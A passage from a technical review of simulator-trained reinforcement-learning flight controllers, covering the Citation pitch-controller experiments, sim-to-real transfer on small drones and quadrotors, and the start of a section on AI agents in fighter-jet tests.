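with the error in radians. An error of 1 degree costs 0.017 and an error of 5 degrees costs 0.44. Squaring makes very small errors almost free, which leaves the policy less reason to chase them. The agent also received −1, and the episode ended, if the pitch rate exceeded 10 degrees per second.

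Neumark trained with various combinations of simulated sensor and actuator effects and got the best results with the elevator's lag on and noise, bias, delay and the rate limit off. The rate limit was the most harmful because it interferes with exploration. SAC may randomly command full nose-up elevator in one step and full nose-down in the next. An elevator limited to 20 degrees per second moves only 0.2 degrees per step, so these commands largely cancel out and the agent never learns what large deflections do.

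The elevator's measured position was meant to make up for this omission. A policy that can compare its last command with the elevator's position has evidence that the elevator is lagging, even if its training included no rate limit. Dally and van Kampen's command increments are another solution, because they kept nose-up commands from changing faster than the rate limit. Neumark did not compare the two designs.

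### Results for the sixteen combinations

Neumark required an acceptable controller to have an nMAE below 10 per cent and control activity below 0.1 radians per second (5.7 degrees per second). Here, nMAE is the summed tracking error divided by the summed size of the command, and control activity is the average speed at which the elevator command changes. Dally and van Kampen use a different formula for nMAE, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

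Four of the ten agents with memory and five of the ten without it met both limits at some point under their training conditions. With all the effects switched on, two agents with memory still met the limits, and none without it did. These counts are small, but control activity rose substantially in every memoryless agent, while no agent with memory got worse by close to a factor of ten.

For the detailed tests, Neumark picked one policy of each type from about 550 saved during training, based mainly on their performance in the training conditions, and tuned a linear controller by hand for comparison. Noise with bias, delay, elevator lag and rate limit could each be switched on or off, giving sixteen combinations. Each controller flew every combination with a sine-wave command and with a sudden step, on both the linear model and a detailed nonlinear model, for 64 runs per controller. Each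 cell below gives nMAE, then control activity in radians per second.

| Controller | Training conditions, sine | All effects, nonlinear model, sine | All effects, nonlinear model, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 5.9%, 0.029 | 6.9%, 0.067 | 8.9%, 0.098 |
| Memoryless network | 6.6%, 0.016 | 8.8%, 0.38 | 11.5%, 0.39 |
| Linear | 4.6%, 0.026 | 71.3%, 0.27 | 55.6%, 0.29 |

The memory network stayed within both limits in all 64 runs. In the hardest run, its control activity was 0.098, just under the limit of 0.1. When Neumark repeated a simpler noisy case 100 times, control activity had a standard deviation of 1.8 per cent. If it varies as much in the hardest run, different random noise could have pushed it over the limit.

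Switching on one effect at a time shows where the differences come from. These results are for the step command on the linear model:

| Effects present | Memory network | Memoryless network | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4%, 0.031 | 8.9%, 10 | 5.0%, 0.025 |
| Lag (training conditions) | 7.1%, 0.038 | 8.1%, 0.026 | 5.6%, 0.045 |
| Lag, noise and bias | 7.0%, 0.086 | 7.9%, 0.46 | 5.9%, 0.57 |
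| Lag and delay | 8.8%, 0.043 | 10.3%, 0.031 | 7.5%, 0.15 |
| Lag and rate limit | 7.7%, 0.039 | 8.7%, 0.026 | 33.8%, 0.24 |
| All | 9.5%, 0.087 | 10.6%, 0.41 | 55.5%, 0.29 |

The controllers did not correct the bias, and could not have done so with these inputs. If the pitch sensor reads 0.23 degrees too high, no other measurement the controller receives gives the true pitch angle, so adding memory does not help either. At 90 metres per second, a flight-path error of this size makes the aircraft climb or descend at about 0.36 metres per second. An altitude loop around the pitch controller, like the one in Dally and van Kampen's design, would respond to the drift by adjusting the target pitch angle.

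The bias affects how to read the tables, because Neumark calculated nMAE from the measured pitch angle, not the true one. A sine wave with a peak of 5 degrees has an average magnitude of 3.2 degrees, and a constant error of 0.23 degrees is about 7 per cent of that. Leaving delay aside, the memory network's true error in the full test could therefore be as high as 14 per cent. The ranking of the controllers doesn't change, since all three had the same sensors, but an nMAE below 10 per cent does not guarantee that the true pitch error was also below 10 per cent.

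### A shaking elevator and a steady nose

With all effects on, the memoryless network tracked the sine wave with an error of 8.8 per cent, even though its elevator command changed at an average of 22 degrees per second, faster than the elevator can move.

Noise explains most of it. A network without memory has only the current reading, so it responds to each random fluctuation as if it were a real movement. Amplifying the noise only slightly is enough to reach the limit on control activity. Noise alone makes successive readings of the elevator's position differ by about 0.05 degrees on average. A policy that copied this noise into its command without amplifying it would already have a control activity of 0.084 radians per second.

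The nose stays steady because the elevator and the aircraft both smooth out fast movements. The elevator lags, completing only about 12 per cent of a commanded change in one 10-millisecond step. The aircraft smooths the motion much further. In Neumark's linear model, one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by 12.7 degrees per second every second, so moving the elevator by a full degree for a single step would change the pitch angle by less than a thousandth of a degree in that time. A tracking score therefore barely reflects the elevator's shaking, and a second measure is needed. On a real aircraft, the shaking would cause vibration and wear out the mechanism.

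In the top row of the table, with perfect sensors and an elevator that responds instantly, the memoryless network's control activity jumped to 10 radians per second, or more than 500 degrees per second, as it swung the elevator from one side to the other. The aircraft had become easier to fly, but the policy had learned to give commands suited to a slow elevator. An instant elevator carries out all of each command within one step instead of 12 per cent of it, so it responds about eight times as strongly in that step. In the worked example, any ratio above 2 made the error grow with alternating sign.

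A milder version of this appeared with the rate limit on and the lag off. For movements smaller than about 2 degrees, an elevator with only a rate limit is quicker than one with a lag, and the memoryless network began to shake again. So making the simulated actuators slower than the real ones is not necessarily cautious.

The memory network controlled the instant elevator smoothly. According to Neumark, this is because the network can infer the elevator's speed from successive positions and so predict how the elevator will respond. This is plausible, but nobody examined what the network had stored.

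Other methods besides memory can reduce shaking. Jansen's smoothing penalty reduced the elevator's shaking with a network that had no memory. Engineers can also filter the measurements. Grondman and colleagues put the rotation rates through a low-pass filter that delays slow signals by about 100 milliseconds, then delayed the control-surface measurements to match. Neumark's study shows that memory works better than doing nothing about the noise, but does not compare it with these simpler methods.

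### The linear controller's failure

The linear controller tracked best of the three in the training conditions, and it could handle noise, bias, delay and lag one at a time, though not always smoothly. It broke down when the rate limit took effect, so its error of 71.3 per cent is not decisive evidence against conventional control.

Neumark deliberately did not tune the linear controller for the rate limit, because that would have required entirely different gains. The thesis presents this as a sign of how much linear controllers depend on an accurate model. This interpretation has some merit, since the networks were not trained with the rate limit either but still handled it.

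But the comparison was uneven. The networks received the elevator's measured position to help them with the rate limit, whereas the linear controller used only the pitch angle and pitch rate. The linear controller's high gains also gave it the best score in the training conditions but left it with less margin in other conditions. Neumark found that a lower gain in the inner loop made the controller less sensitive to delay and brought its step response close to that of the memory network under an extended delay.

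Grondman and colleagues had published the rate limit seven years earlier, and their control laws, which do not learn, used pseudo-control hedging to deal with it. The controller estimates how far the real control surfaces fall short of the commanded response and slows the target by that amount, so that it doesn't command more than the actuators can deliver. They flew these control laws on the Citation itself. A fair test of whether a learned policy handles the actuators better than conventional control would need a baseline of this kind.

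### The simulator that stood in for the aircraft

Neumark used the nonlinear model as a substitute for the real Citation. Moving from the linear model to the nonlinear one made almost no difference. With all effects on, the memory network's error on the sine wave rose from 6.7 to 6.9 per cent. Neumark concludes that a simple linear model is enough to train a controller for this aircraft, because the Citation behaves almost linearly in normal flight.

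That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tests sensors and actuators well but aerodynamics only weakly. The linear model approximates the nonlinear one at the exact airspeed, altitude and weight of the tests, and the commands never exceeded 5 degrees. The two models therefore agree closely on control effectiveness, so in the terms of the worked example, the ratio b/b̂ stayed close to 1 throughout. If the nonlinear model's control effectiveness is wrong by 13 per cent, the linear model's is too, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

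Even the actuators were easier to control in Neumark's standard tests than on the aircraft. Grondman and colleagues measured a delay of about 40 milliseconds between a command and the start of the elevator's response, in addition to the lag, while Neumark's tests used a delay of 10 milliseconds.

In one extra test, Neumark increased the command delay to 50 milliseconds, closer to the measured value, with the lag and sensor delays on but no noise or rate limit. After a step command, the memory network oscillated for about four seconds before settling, with an error of 9.3 per cent and a control activity of 0.071. The memoryless network kept oscillating on the linear model, and on the nonlinear model it took about twelve seconds to settle. Noise and bias had added about 0.05 to the memory network's control activity in the earlier step test, so a run with noise and a realistic command delay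 would probably have exceeded the limit of 0.1.

The standard sensor delays caused less trouble. Neumark argues convincingly that this is because the quantities with the longest delays mostly change slowly. A pitch angle from 90 milliseconds ago is usually still close to the present one, and the pitch rate, which can change much faster, arrives after only 15 milliseconds. However, Grondman and colleagues list a delay of 90 milliseconds for the pitch rate as well, with 52 readings a second instead of the 1,000 in Neumark's table, so the later flights presumably used a faster sensor. A policy that depends on prompt pitch-rate readings might not have worked on the same aircraft a few years earlier.

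Several other known properties of the Citation were missing from the simulation:

- The control cables stretch under load, so the ratio between the movement of the servo motor and that of the elevator depends on the force of the air. This changes control effectiveness directly.
- The rate limit is not constant. Grondman and colleagues measured an average of 19.7 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 4.8.
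- The boom that carries the angle-of-attack vane vibrates at 10 Hz. A memory can average out random noise, but a regular vibration looks more like real motion.
- The pitch-angle sensor delivers 52 readings a second, so about half of the controller's steps would reuse an old value. Neumark assumed a new reading at every step.

Adding these effects would take modest work, since Grondman and colleagues had already put the boom's vibration into their own sensor model.

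### Other airspeeds and turbulence

The networks flew only at the airspeed, altitude and weight for which they had trained. An earlier experiment in the same thesis suggests that they may have performed worse at other airspeeds. Neumark trained memoryless policies to track a pitch rate at 90 metres per second, with ideal sensors and an ideal elevator, using several reward functions. The most accurate policy had an error of 0.3 per cent. At 135 metres per second, where the air exerts 2.3 times as much pressure, it moved the elevator violently back and forth and its error rose to 26 per cent. A conventional controller with fixed gains had an error of 0.5 per cent at both speeds.

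A policy trained with a weaker version of the same reward was less accurate at 90 metres per second, with an error of 1.7 per cent, but did better at 135, where its error fell to 1.1 per cent. It made gentler corrections, so it could tolerate a more powerful elevator. Neumark chose the stronger reward for the later pitch-angle controllers. Memory might protect them from the same problem, as it did with the instant elevator, but this has not been tested.

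All the controllers, including the conventional one, failed badly at 38 per cent of the training pressure. The cause may be an error in the simulated aircraft rather than in the controllers. One coefficient in the published model for that condition is positive, but it should be negative, as it is in the models for the other two conditions.

Neumark recommends testing near the stall, where the aircraft's behaviour is least linear. The Citation II model in *Identification of a Cessna Citation II Model Based on Flight Test Data* is valid throughout the normal flight envelope before the stall, but simulating flight beyond that requires new data.

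None of the runs included turbulence, which would be a particularly interesting test of the memory network. The network keeps the elevator steady by discounting rapid changes in its measurements. A gust also begins with a rapid change, and the network did not have to distinguish gusts from noise in any of the runs.

### Checking a policy that has a memory

In the pitch-rate experiment, Neumark found a fault that had not shown up in any tracking score. One policy never moved the elevator beyond about 14 degrees in one direction, although the elevator's limit was almost 29. Another policy, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, had no such restriction. Neumark saw the fault clearly after calculating the policy's output for a grid of pitch rates and angles of attack and plotting the result as a surface. This check is thorough, takes little effort, and needs no model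 of the aircraft.

If the network has memory, engineers can still test it with sequences of measurements, but they can no longer go through its possible situations one by one. Its output depends on the six current inputs and on what the LSTM layer has stored, which is 128 more numbers for a layer of 64 units. Van Wesel and Goodloe argue for frozen policies on the grounds that the same input always produces the same output. This holds for a network with memory only if "input" includes the stored numbers.

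The memory also starts out empty, and the layer needs time to build up context. As a result, the memory network flicked the elevator at the start of each simulated flight, even though every measurement and command was zero. On the aircraft, this would happen when the crew switched the controller on.

Neumark also doubts whether the Citation's flight computer can run an LSTM network at the required speed, and recommends testing it on the real hardware. The layer has about 18,000 weights, so running it 100 times a second takes roughly two million multiplications per second, a light load for most modern processors. A ground test would show whether the computer is fast enough and how large the jolt is when the controller takes over.

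## Simulator-trained controllers on small unmanned aircraft

The SAC controllers for the Citation have flown only in simulation, so their tests compare one model with another. Several groups have flown simulator-trained policies on small unmanned aircraft, where a bad policy may break only a foam wing or a set of propellers. Those flights show how the policies perform when the simulator is wrong, and which changes to the training help.

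### The Skywalker X8

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to control the roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed of a simulated Skywalker X8, a small flying wing. The network coped with severe simulated turbulence and stabilised the aircraft from more starting conditions than a PID controller, the standard linear design that responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. They did not determine the size of the simulation-to-reality gap, and argued only that a policy might fly well at the first attempt if the gap was small. Their model for large angles of attack came from theory that nobody had checked by experiment.

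In September 2021 the same group flew a real X8 in Norway with a policy trained with SAC (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021, *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*). The aircraft weighs 3.8 kilograms and has no tail. Each wing has one control surface, called an elevon. The elevons pitch the aircraft when they move together and roll it when they move in opposite directions. The policy commanded them 50 times a second, while the pilot or a conventional autopilot handled the throttle. The pilot could take over at any time with a switch.

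The simulator combined wind-tunnel measurements with computer calculations of the airflow. To test it, the team moved the real aircraft's elevons rapidly for 15 seconds and compared the measured forces and moments with the simulator's predictions. They found significant discrepancies, particularly in the moment that pitches the nose up or down.

The team's main answer to these errors was *domain randomisation*, which means training on many slightly different simulated aircraft instead of one. Let μ be the set of numbers that defines an aircraft, such as its control effectiveness and damping, and let G(π, μ) be the return of policy π on that aircraft. Training then aims to

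maximise E[ G(π, μ) ], with μ drawn at random from a chosen range

For the X8, the program drew a new value for each coefficient at the start of every simulated flight, so the policy trained on many different versions of the aircraft. A trick that works on only one version earns little reward on average, which makes the policy less likely to exploit the simulator's particular errors. The ranges were wider for the effects of rotation, which were calculated rather than measured in the wind tunnel. The program also varied the wind between 0 and 15 metres per second and added turbulence, drifting sensor noise and irregular timing.

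A policy that has to fly many aircraft benefits from information about which one it is flying. The X8 network therefore received the last ten sets of measurements, which covered a fifth of a second and included its own earlier commands. A version that received only the latest set never learned to hold the commanded attitude consistently. Bøhn and colleagues found that a recurrent network, the family that includes Neumark's LSTM, controlled the aircraft about as well, but they preferred the list of past measurements because it was simpler.

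Training took surprisingly little data. The policy stopped improving after about 40,000 steps, or 13 minutes of simulated flight. The team also flew a policy trained for only 10,000 steps, just over three minutes, which followed commands reasonably well except in the most aggressive manoeuvres. These figures exclude 5,000 steps of random commands that the team put in the replay buffer beforehand, so the shortest training used five minutes of data in total.

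Dally and van Kampen's inner network needed a million steps, and most of their training runs failed. The three X8 runs, which had different random starting points, ended within a few per cent of each other. Part of the reason for this difference is that the X8 policy did not have to control sideslip or altitude. Its reward was also simple, giving points for keeping the roll and pitch errors within 3 degrees and the rates low. The X8 team also used hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as if the attitude the aircraft reached had been the target.

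### A simulated delay ten times too long

The first policies flown on the X8 made the aircraft oscillate, especially in pitch, although nothing similar had happened in the simulator. The team had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it in the air.

Bøhn and colleagues first suspected that the simulated aircraft had too much natural damping. They cut its pitch damping by a factor of ten and trained again, which reduced the oscillations but left them significant. They then took a policy trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds between command and effect, their estimate for the real system, and tested it in simulation with longer delays. It oscillated much as the aircraft had. A policy trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillation.

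The team believes the real delay is far shorter than 100 milliseconds, yet training with a 100-millisecond delay worked. If an aircraft oscillates once a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds makes each correction 36 degrees of a cycle late, and a delay of 10 milliseconds makes it 3.6 degrees late. A policy that stays stable with the longer delay therefore has about 32 degrees to spare with the shorter one. Control engineers call this reserve phase margin and routinely design for it. It can absorb lags that the simulator represents badly, whatever their source. The team never established exactly which simulator error had caused the oscillations.

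Neumark's memoryless network shook the elevator violently when the elevator responded faster than in training. The X8 policy, by contrast, worked on a system that was probably faster than the simulated one. Its list of past measurements may have helped, as may a training penalty for abrupt changes in the command, but no experiment separated their effects.

Bøhn and colleagues say both the long delay and the varied dynamics are crucial for transfer. Their evidence for the delay is stronger, because they publish flights from before and after that change but none of a policy trained without varied dynamics.

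Randomisation also left some errors in place, because varying a quantity around a wrong central value still teaches the policy that value on average. The X8 rolled more slowly to the left than to the right, and the team traced this to the simulated propeller, whose torque was too strong. The policy had learned to counteract torque that was mostly absent on the real aircraft. In a brief flight test, the aircraft rolled more evenly with a new policy trained without propeller torque.

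The policy also left a steady error in the roll and pitch angles, which had not appeared in this form in the simulator. A PID controller removes such errors by responding to their accumulated sum. The network received a similar sum, but around level flight it responded slightly in the wrong direction. The team tried several changes to training, including different rewards and different ways of accumulating the error, but none eliminated the problem. They eliminated it by measuring the steady error in flight and adding it to the commanded angle. When the X8 followed waypoints, the guidance loop made this correction automatically, much as the altitude loop had compensated for pitch errors in Dally and van Kampen's simulations.

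### Comparison with the standard autopilot

Bøhn and colleagues compared the policy with the PID controller from ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot, running both on the same hardware. They tested each on a series of sudden changes in commanded roll and pitch angle, on a day when the wind averaged 12.5 metres per second, about 70 per cent of the aircraft's cruising speed.

The policy and the PID controller responded about equally fast, but the policy had its usual steady-state error. On a measure that combines the size and frequency of elevon movements, the policy scored 2 per cent worse than the PID controller in the roll manoeuvre and 44 per cent worse in the pitch manoeuvre. The team suggests that gusts may explain the difference between the manoeuvres.

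Between the two sets of flights, the aircraft suffered structural damage while the policy was not in control. The team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape, which changed the elevon position needed for level flight. The policy therefore flew a slightly different aircraft from the PID controller, without retraining. This is good evidence of robustness, but it makes the comparison less exact. Bøhn and colleagues give no tracking errors for the comparison, so their claim of "comparable" performance rests mostly on how similar the plotted responses look.

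Near level flight, the policy's measured response to a pitch error was about three times as strong as ArduPlane's, and its response to pitch rate, which damps the motion, was about seven times as strong. ArduPlane reduces its control-surface deflections as airspeed rises. The policy had not learned to do this, although it received the airspeed as an input and had trained at 13 to 26 metres per second, a range over which the force from a given deflection quadruples.

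### Perched landings

The X8 mostly flew in conditions that its model described fairly well. Researchers at the University of Bristol chose the perched landing, a manoeuvre that depends on the aerodynamics that are hardest to model. A small aircraft pitches up sharply close to the ground, deliberately stalls and uses the drag to stop, as a bird does. The Bristol aircraft is a foam trainer whose wings sweep forwards and backwards in flight, which pitches the nose far more powerfully than its small elevator can. Each attempt starts 40 metres from the target, 5 metres up and at about 13 metres per second, with the throttle closed.

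The flight tests used an imaginary flat surface in the air as the ground. When the aircraft passed through it, the policy disengaged and the autopilot recovered the aircraft for another attempt. This allowed six to eight attempts on most batteries.

In *Reinforcement learning for a perched landing in the presence of wind* (2021), Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues added steady wind and gusts to the simulator. Policies trained in these conditions earned higher mean rewards in real flight than policies trained in still air.

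A year later, the group made the simulation more varied and improved the learning process (Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2022, *Improvements in learning to control perched landings*). They used the wind-trained policy as their baseline and added sensor noise, random accelerations, communication delay and different starting speeds and pitch angles to the simulation. They kept the same underlying wind-tunnel model and did not vary the aerodynamic coefficients. Each policy trained on about a million simulated landings, and for each version the team flew the best of five policies.

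The reward is the product of five scores, one for each error measured at touchdown, so a single large error makes the whole reward small. The reward for a perfect landing is about 1. Missing the target by 15 metres reduces it to about 0.04, even if everything else is perfect.

| Flight session | Policy | Mean simulated reward | Mean reward in flight | Mean position error in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
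| First | Baseline | 0.099 | 0.006 | 15.7 m |
| First | More randomisation | 0.113 | 0.011 | 19.0 m |
| Second | Baseline | 0.099 | 0.008 | 20.8 m |
| Second | More randomisation, better learning | 0.175 | 0.044 | 14.6 m |
| Second | The same, with airspeed as an input | 0.178 | 0.036 | 20.8 m |

More randomisation on its own made real landings worse. The policy's mean reward was 0.011, higher than the baseline's, but it falls to 0.001 without a single attempt that scored 0.248. The policy had learned to sweep the wings forward and pitch up early. This worked in simulation, but in flight the aircraft often lost lift and dropped well short of the target. Every simulated aircraft stalled in the same way, so the added noise had not made the policy robust to an error in the simulated stall.

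The policy in the fourth row did better. It combined the extra randomisation with a larger network, four successive observations as input and two retuned learning settings. On the second day, its mean position error was 6.2 metres (30 per cent) smaller than the baseline's. Its reward was more than five times the baseline's, although four of its 23 attempts accounted for 86 per cent of its total.

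The flights don't show that the difference between simulated and real landings became smaller, however. The wind on the second day was about 5 metres per second, with gusts up to 8. In a simulated headwind of 6 metres per second, the baseline earned 0.009, almost exactly its reward in flight. The improved policy earned 0.090 in the same simulated wind but only 0.044 in flight. It seems to have landed better because it was a better policy to begin with. In simulation, retuning the two learning settings had helped more than any other single change. (The simulated figures are averages over five policies, so this comparison is only approximate.)

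Fletcher and colleagues conclude that a significant reality gap remained and suggest more wind-tunnel tests, measurements from flight or varying the aerodynamics. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Application of Reinforcement Learning to the Flight Control*, Fletcher describes much of the perching work as an effort to overcome an incomplete or inaccurate simulator. Fletcher also proposes a system that would learn aerobatic manoeuvres only from real flight, but tests it only in simulation.

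If the task allows it, engineers can keep the policy away from conditions the model does not cover. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, estimated the aerodynamics of a small fixed-wing drone from three flights. They found that stalling was one of the main difficulties, so they penalised high angles of attack during training instead of modelling flight beyond the stall. Their policy commanded the throttle and control surfaces directly and intercepted other drones in real flight.

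### The cost of randomisation

Quadrotors, which steer by changing the speeds of their four propellers, are easier to experiment with than winged aircraft because they have no wing to stall and can fly in a netted room. Researchers can therefore fly policies that they expect to fail.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how much randomisation a policy needs. They used two racing quadrotors, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. The larger one has about twice the thrust for its weight and responds more than twice as strongly in pitch. For each aircraft they trained four policies, randomly varying every parameter in the model by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both aircraft. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a seven-gate course as the battery ran down. The table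 gives the mean reward, which mainly measures progress around the course.

| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, flown | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| ±10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| ±20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| ±30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General policy | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The policies trained without variation scored best in simulation but failed in flight, where they passed 5 to 13 gates, compared with 35 to 49 for the policies trained with variation for one aircraft. Ten per cent variation was enough for the transfer to work. With more variation, the real and simulated rewards moved closer together, but mainly because the simulated reward fell. A small gap between the two rewards is therefore not a sufficient goal, since a slow, cautious policy can also have one.

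The worked example with one variable shows where the cost comes from. Let the control input be u = −g·x, so that each step multiplies the error by 1 − g·b. If one gain g has to suit every aircraft with b between b₁ and b₂, the gain that keeps the worst multiplier as small as possible is

g = 2 / (b₁ + b₂), which gives a worst multiplier of (b₂ − b₁) / (b₂ + b₁)

For a variation of 10 per cent, this is 0.1, so each step removes at least 90 per cent of the error. For 30 per cent, it is 0.3. Ferede and colleagues trained the general policy with pitch responses from 200 to 800 in their units, which gives 0.6. On an aircraft at either end of that range, the shared gain removes 40 per cent of the error per step, whereas a gain chosen for that aircraft would remove all of it. Randomised training maximises the average result rather than the worst one, but it requires the same kind of compromise.

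In flight, the general policy received 17 per cent less reward than the best specialised policy on the small quadrotor and 15 per cent less on the large one. It passed as many gates as the specialised policy with 10 per cent variation on the large quadrotor, but 31 against 39 on the small one. The general policy could fly both quadrotors, whereas in simulation, policies specialised for one crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs on the other, even with 30 per cent variation.

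A policy could avoid the compromise by identifying which aircraft it is flying. Ferede and colleagues tried adding recent states and commands to the network's input, and even the true parameters of the simulated aircraft, but saw no clear improvement. They call this unexpected, and it conflicts with the X8 results, where past measurements were essential. A network given the exact parameters should do at least as well as one without them, so the training was probably too short or too poorly tuned for the network to use them. A better-trained general policy might therefore lose less than 15 to 17 per cent.

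### Updating a policy within seconds

Engineers can also use flight data to correct the simulator. For each moment of a flight, they calculate the difference between the measured acceleration and the one that the model predicts for the same state x and command u:

correction = measured acceleration − predicted acceleration(x, u)

A small neural network learns this correction as a function of x and u, and the simulator adds it to its prediction. If the model in the worked example used b̂ where the aircraft has b, the correction would be (b − b̂)·u.

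Engineers often correct the simulator once, retrain the policy and then stop updating it. *Learning on the Fly* by Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) cites earlier work that collected 75 minutes of flight data for such a correction. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combines measured parameters, compensation for delays, randomisation and simulated noise, and reports that its fixed policies flew a real quadrotor without tuning for individual tasks.

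Pan and colleagues repeated the correction during flight. Their quadrotor started with a policy trained on a very simple model. Every 3 seconds, a computer on the ground updated the correction using the last 2 to 5 seconds of flight, and every 5 seconds it retrained the policy in the corrected simulator. Retraining took about 1.5 seconds because the simulator was differentiable, which means the program could calculate directly how a small change in each of the policy's weights would alter the reward, whereas SAC has to estimate this from many trials.

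For exact comparisons, the team used a more realistic simulator instead of the aircraft. The table gives the average distance from a hovering target, in metres, under a constant disturbance of 0, 0.5 or 2 metres per second squared along each axis.

| Policy | No disturbance | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, fixed | 0.128 | 0.328 | 1.228 |
| Fixed policy trained with randomisation | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
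| Updated every 5 seconds | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.105 |

The randomised policy, which also received a running estimate of the disturbance, had trained with disturbances of up to 1 metre per second squared. Within that range it hovered as accurately as the updated policy and followed a circle about three times as accurately. Under the large disturbance, which was outside that range, the randomised policy crashed while following the circle, whereas the updated policy kept flying with an error of 0.35 metres.

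Pan and colleagues tested the policy on real hardware, comparing it with its starting version during the same flight. They attached a stand to a 190-gram quadrotor, which raised its mass to 260 grams, and pointed a fan at it. The policy learned to compensate after two or three updates, which took 10 to 15 seconds. A 600-gram quadrotor that at first followed a figure-eight badly also improved greatly within a few updates.

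Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, used a similar method to make a quadrotor fly faster. Their program also speeds up the commanded path as long as the predicted tracking error stays below a threshold, and slows it down when the error grows. Each update took about 9 seconds on a powerful graphics processor on the ground. Over roughly 100 seconds of flight, the top speed on a straight back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. On a figure-eight, the final lap took 2.60 seconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.24 seconds within the same command limits.

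The team then added 60 grams to the 192-gram quadrotor, clipped its propeller tips, and finally made both changes together. The existing policy tracked badly after each change, but the error dropped sharply after a single update. In an inspection task with wind from a fan, the time to complete the course fell from 12 to 7 seconds after two minutes of learning.

Some of the extra speed came from the program commanding faster flight rather than from learning about the aircraft. In a simulated test in wind that separated the two effects, the top speed rose from 2.6 to 6.8 metres per second with the full method, and reached 4.7 with the adjustable path but no learned correction.

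More flight data does not always improve a policy. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026) describes an indoor drone whose simulator-trained network learned further from recorded flights by imitating a cautious reference controller. The drone flew best early in this extra training and tended to get worse as the training continued. The developers could test each version and keep the best. By contrast, the systems built by Pan and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues used each new policy without testing it separately.

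### What carries over to a crewed jet

The X8's trouble with delay is relevant to the Citation, whose readings of pitch angle and angle of attack arrive late. The right amount of extra delay in training would differ, since it depends on how quickly the aircraft and its actuators respond. But an engineer could test a jet's policy the same way, by lengthening the delay in simulation and seeing when the policy starts to oscillate. Neumark's test with a longer command delay was a check of this kind.

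The perched landings give reason for caution about using learned controllers to recover aircraft that have gone out of control, which is one of the main uses researchers have in mind. Such an aircraft may well be close to the stall or beyond it, and the flight-test model of the Citation II is valid only before the stall. Randomising noise, wind and delay would not correct a stall that the model represents wrongly. Engineers would have to vary the simulated stall behaviour over a plausible range, and they may have little data for choosing that range for a particular jet.

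The drawback of randomisation also applies to jets, because control force rises with speed. A single gain for the whole range from 90 to 140 metres per second has a worst multiplier of 0.42. A jet measures its airspeed, so its controller can avoid this compromise. But the X8 policy shows that supplying the measurement is not enough, so engineers need to check whether the policy uses it. They could also scale the policy's output according to airspeed, as ArduPlane does.

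Several quadrotor projects reduced their dependence on the simulator by leaving the fastest loops to a conventional controller. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) replaced only the loop that controls position and velocity and kept the PID controllers for attitude and rotation rate. The policy moved from simulator to quadrotor without tuning and followed a figure-eight more accurately than a PID outer loop. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an INDI controller for the inner loop, and the results suggest that it compensated for part of the model's error. The same arrangement would suit the Citation, which has already flown with INDI. However, a policy in the outer loop can do little about a jammed rudder if the inner loop cannot handle it.

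Even with an expensive aircraft, engineers could develop a policy by flying it, finding the fault and training again. The Citation's crew flew the online learner's seven unsuccessful trials safely, and the Bristol method of landing on an imaginary surface in the air would also suit a jet. But the X8 team could fly many policies in quick succession, including some that barely stayed in the air, and Ferede and colleagues could fly a policy that they had good reason to expect would fail. On a jet, each attempt requires a crew, fuel and a safe altitude, so engineers would make fewer attempts and find fewer of the simulator's errors.

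Updating a policy within seconds depends much more on the quadrotor itself. Pan and colleagues' two aircraft can produce 7.5 and 5.8 times their weight in thrust, and their motors have time constants of 25 and 33 milliseconds. The Citation's elevator takes more than twice as long to respond as these motors, even before it reaches its rate limit. In an empty room, a quadrotor with this much spare thrust can safely drift a metre off course for ten seconds while the program learns, but a jet with a damaged tail may not stay controllable for that long.

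The data are also better in the laboratory. Cameras around the room measured the quadrotor's position and attitude 100 times a second, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate measurements with little delay. Their quadrotor also flew the same aggressive figure repeatedly, which gave the program plenty of informative data about that figure. On a passenger jet in cruise, a learned correction would be short of informative data, as iADP is in steady flight.

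## Simulator-trained agents on fighter jets

Since December 2022, simulator-trained agents have controlled full-size fighter jets, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. In the cases where the agents' commands have been made public, the agents chose manoeuvres and a conventional flight controller moved the control surfaces. Engineers revised the agents on the ground between flights, much as the X8 team did with its drone.

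Most of the evidence comes from press releases and presentations by the organisations that ran the tests. These sources contain few measurements, so they support much weaker conclusions than the Citation papers do.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In the programme's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, agents flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry. The agent used soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the Citation studies, and switched between several policies that each specialised in one aspect of the fight.

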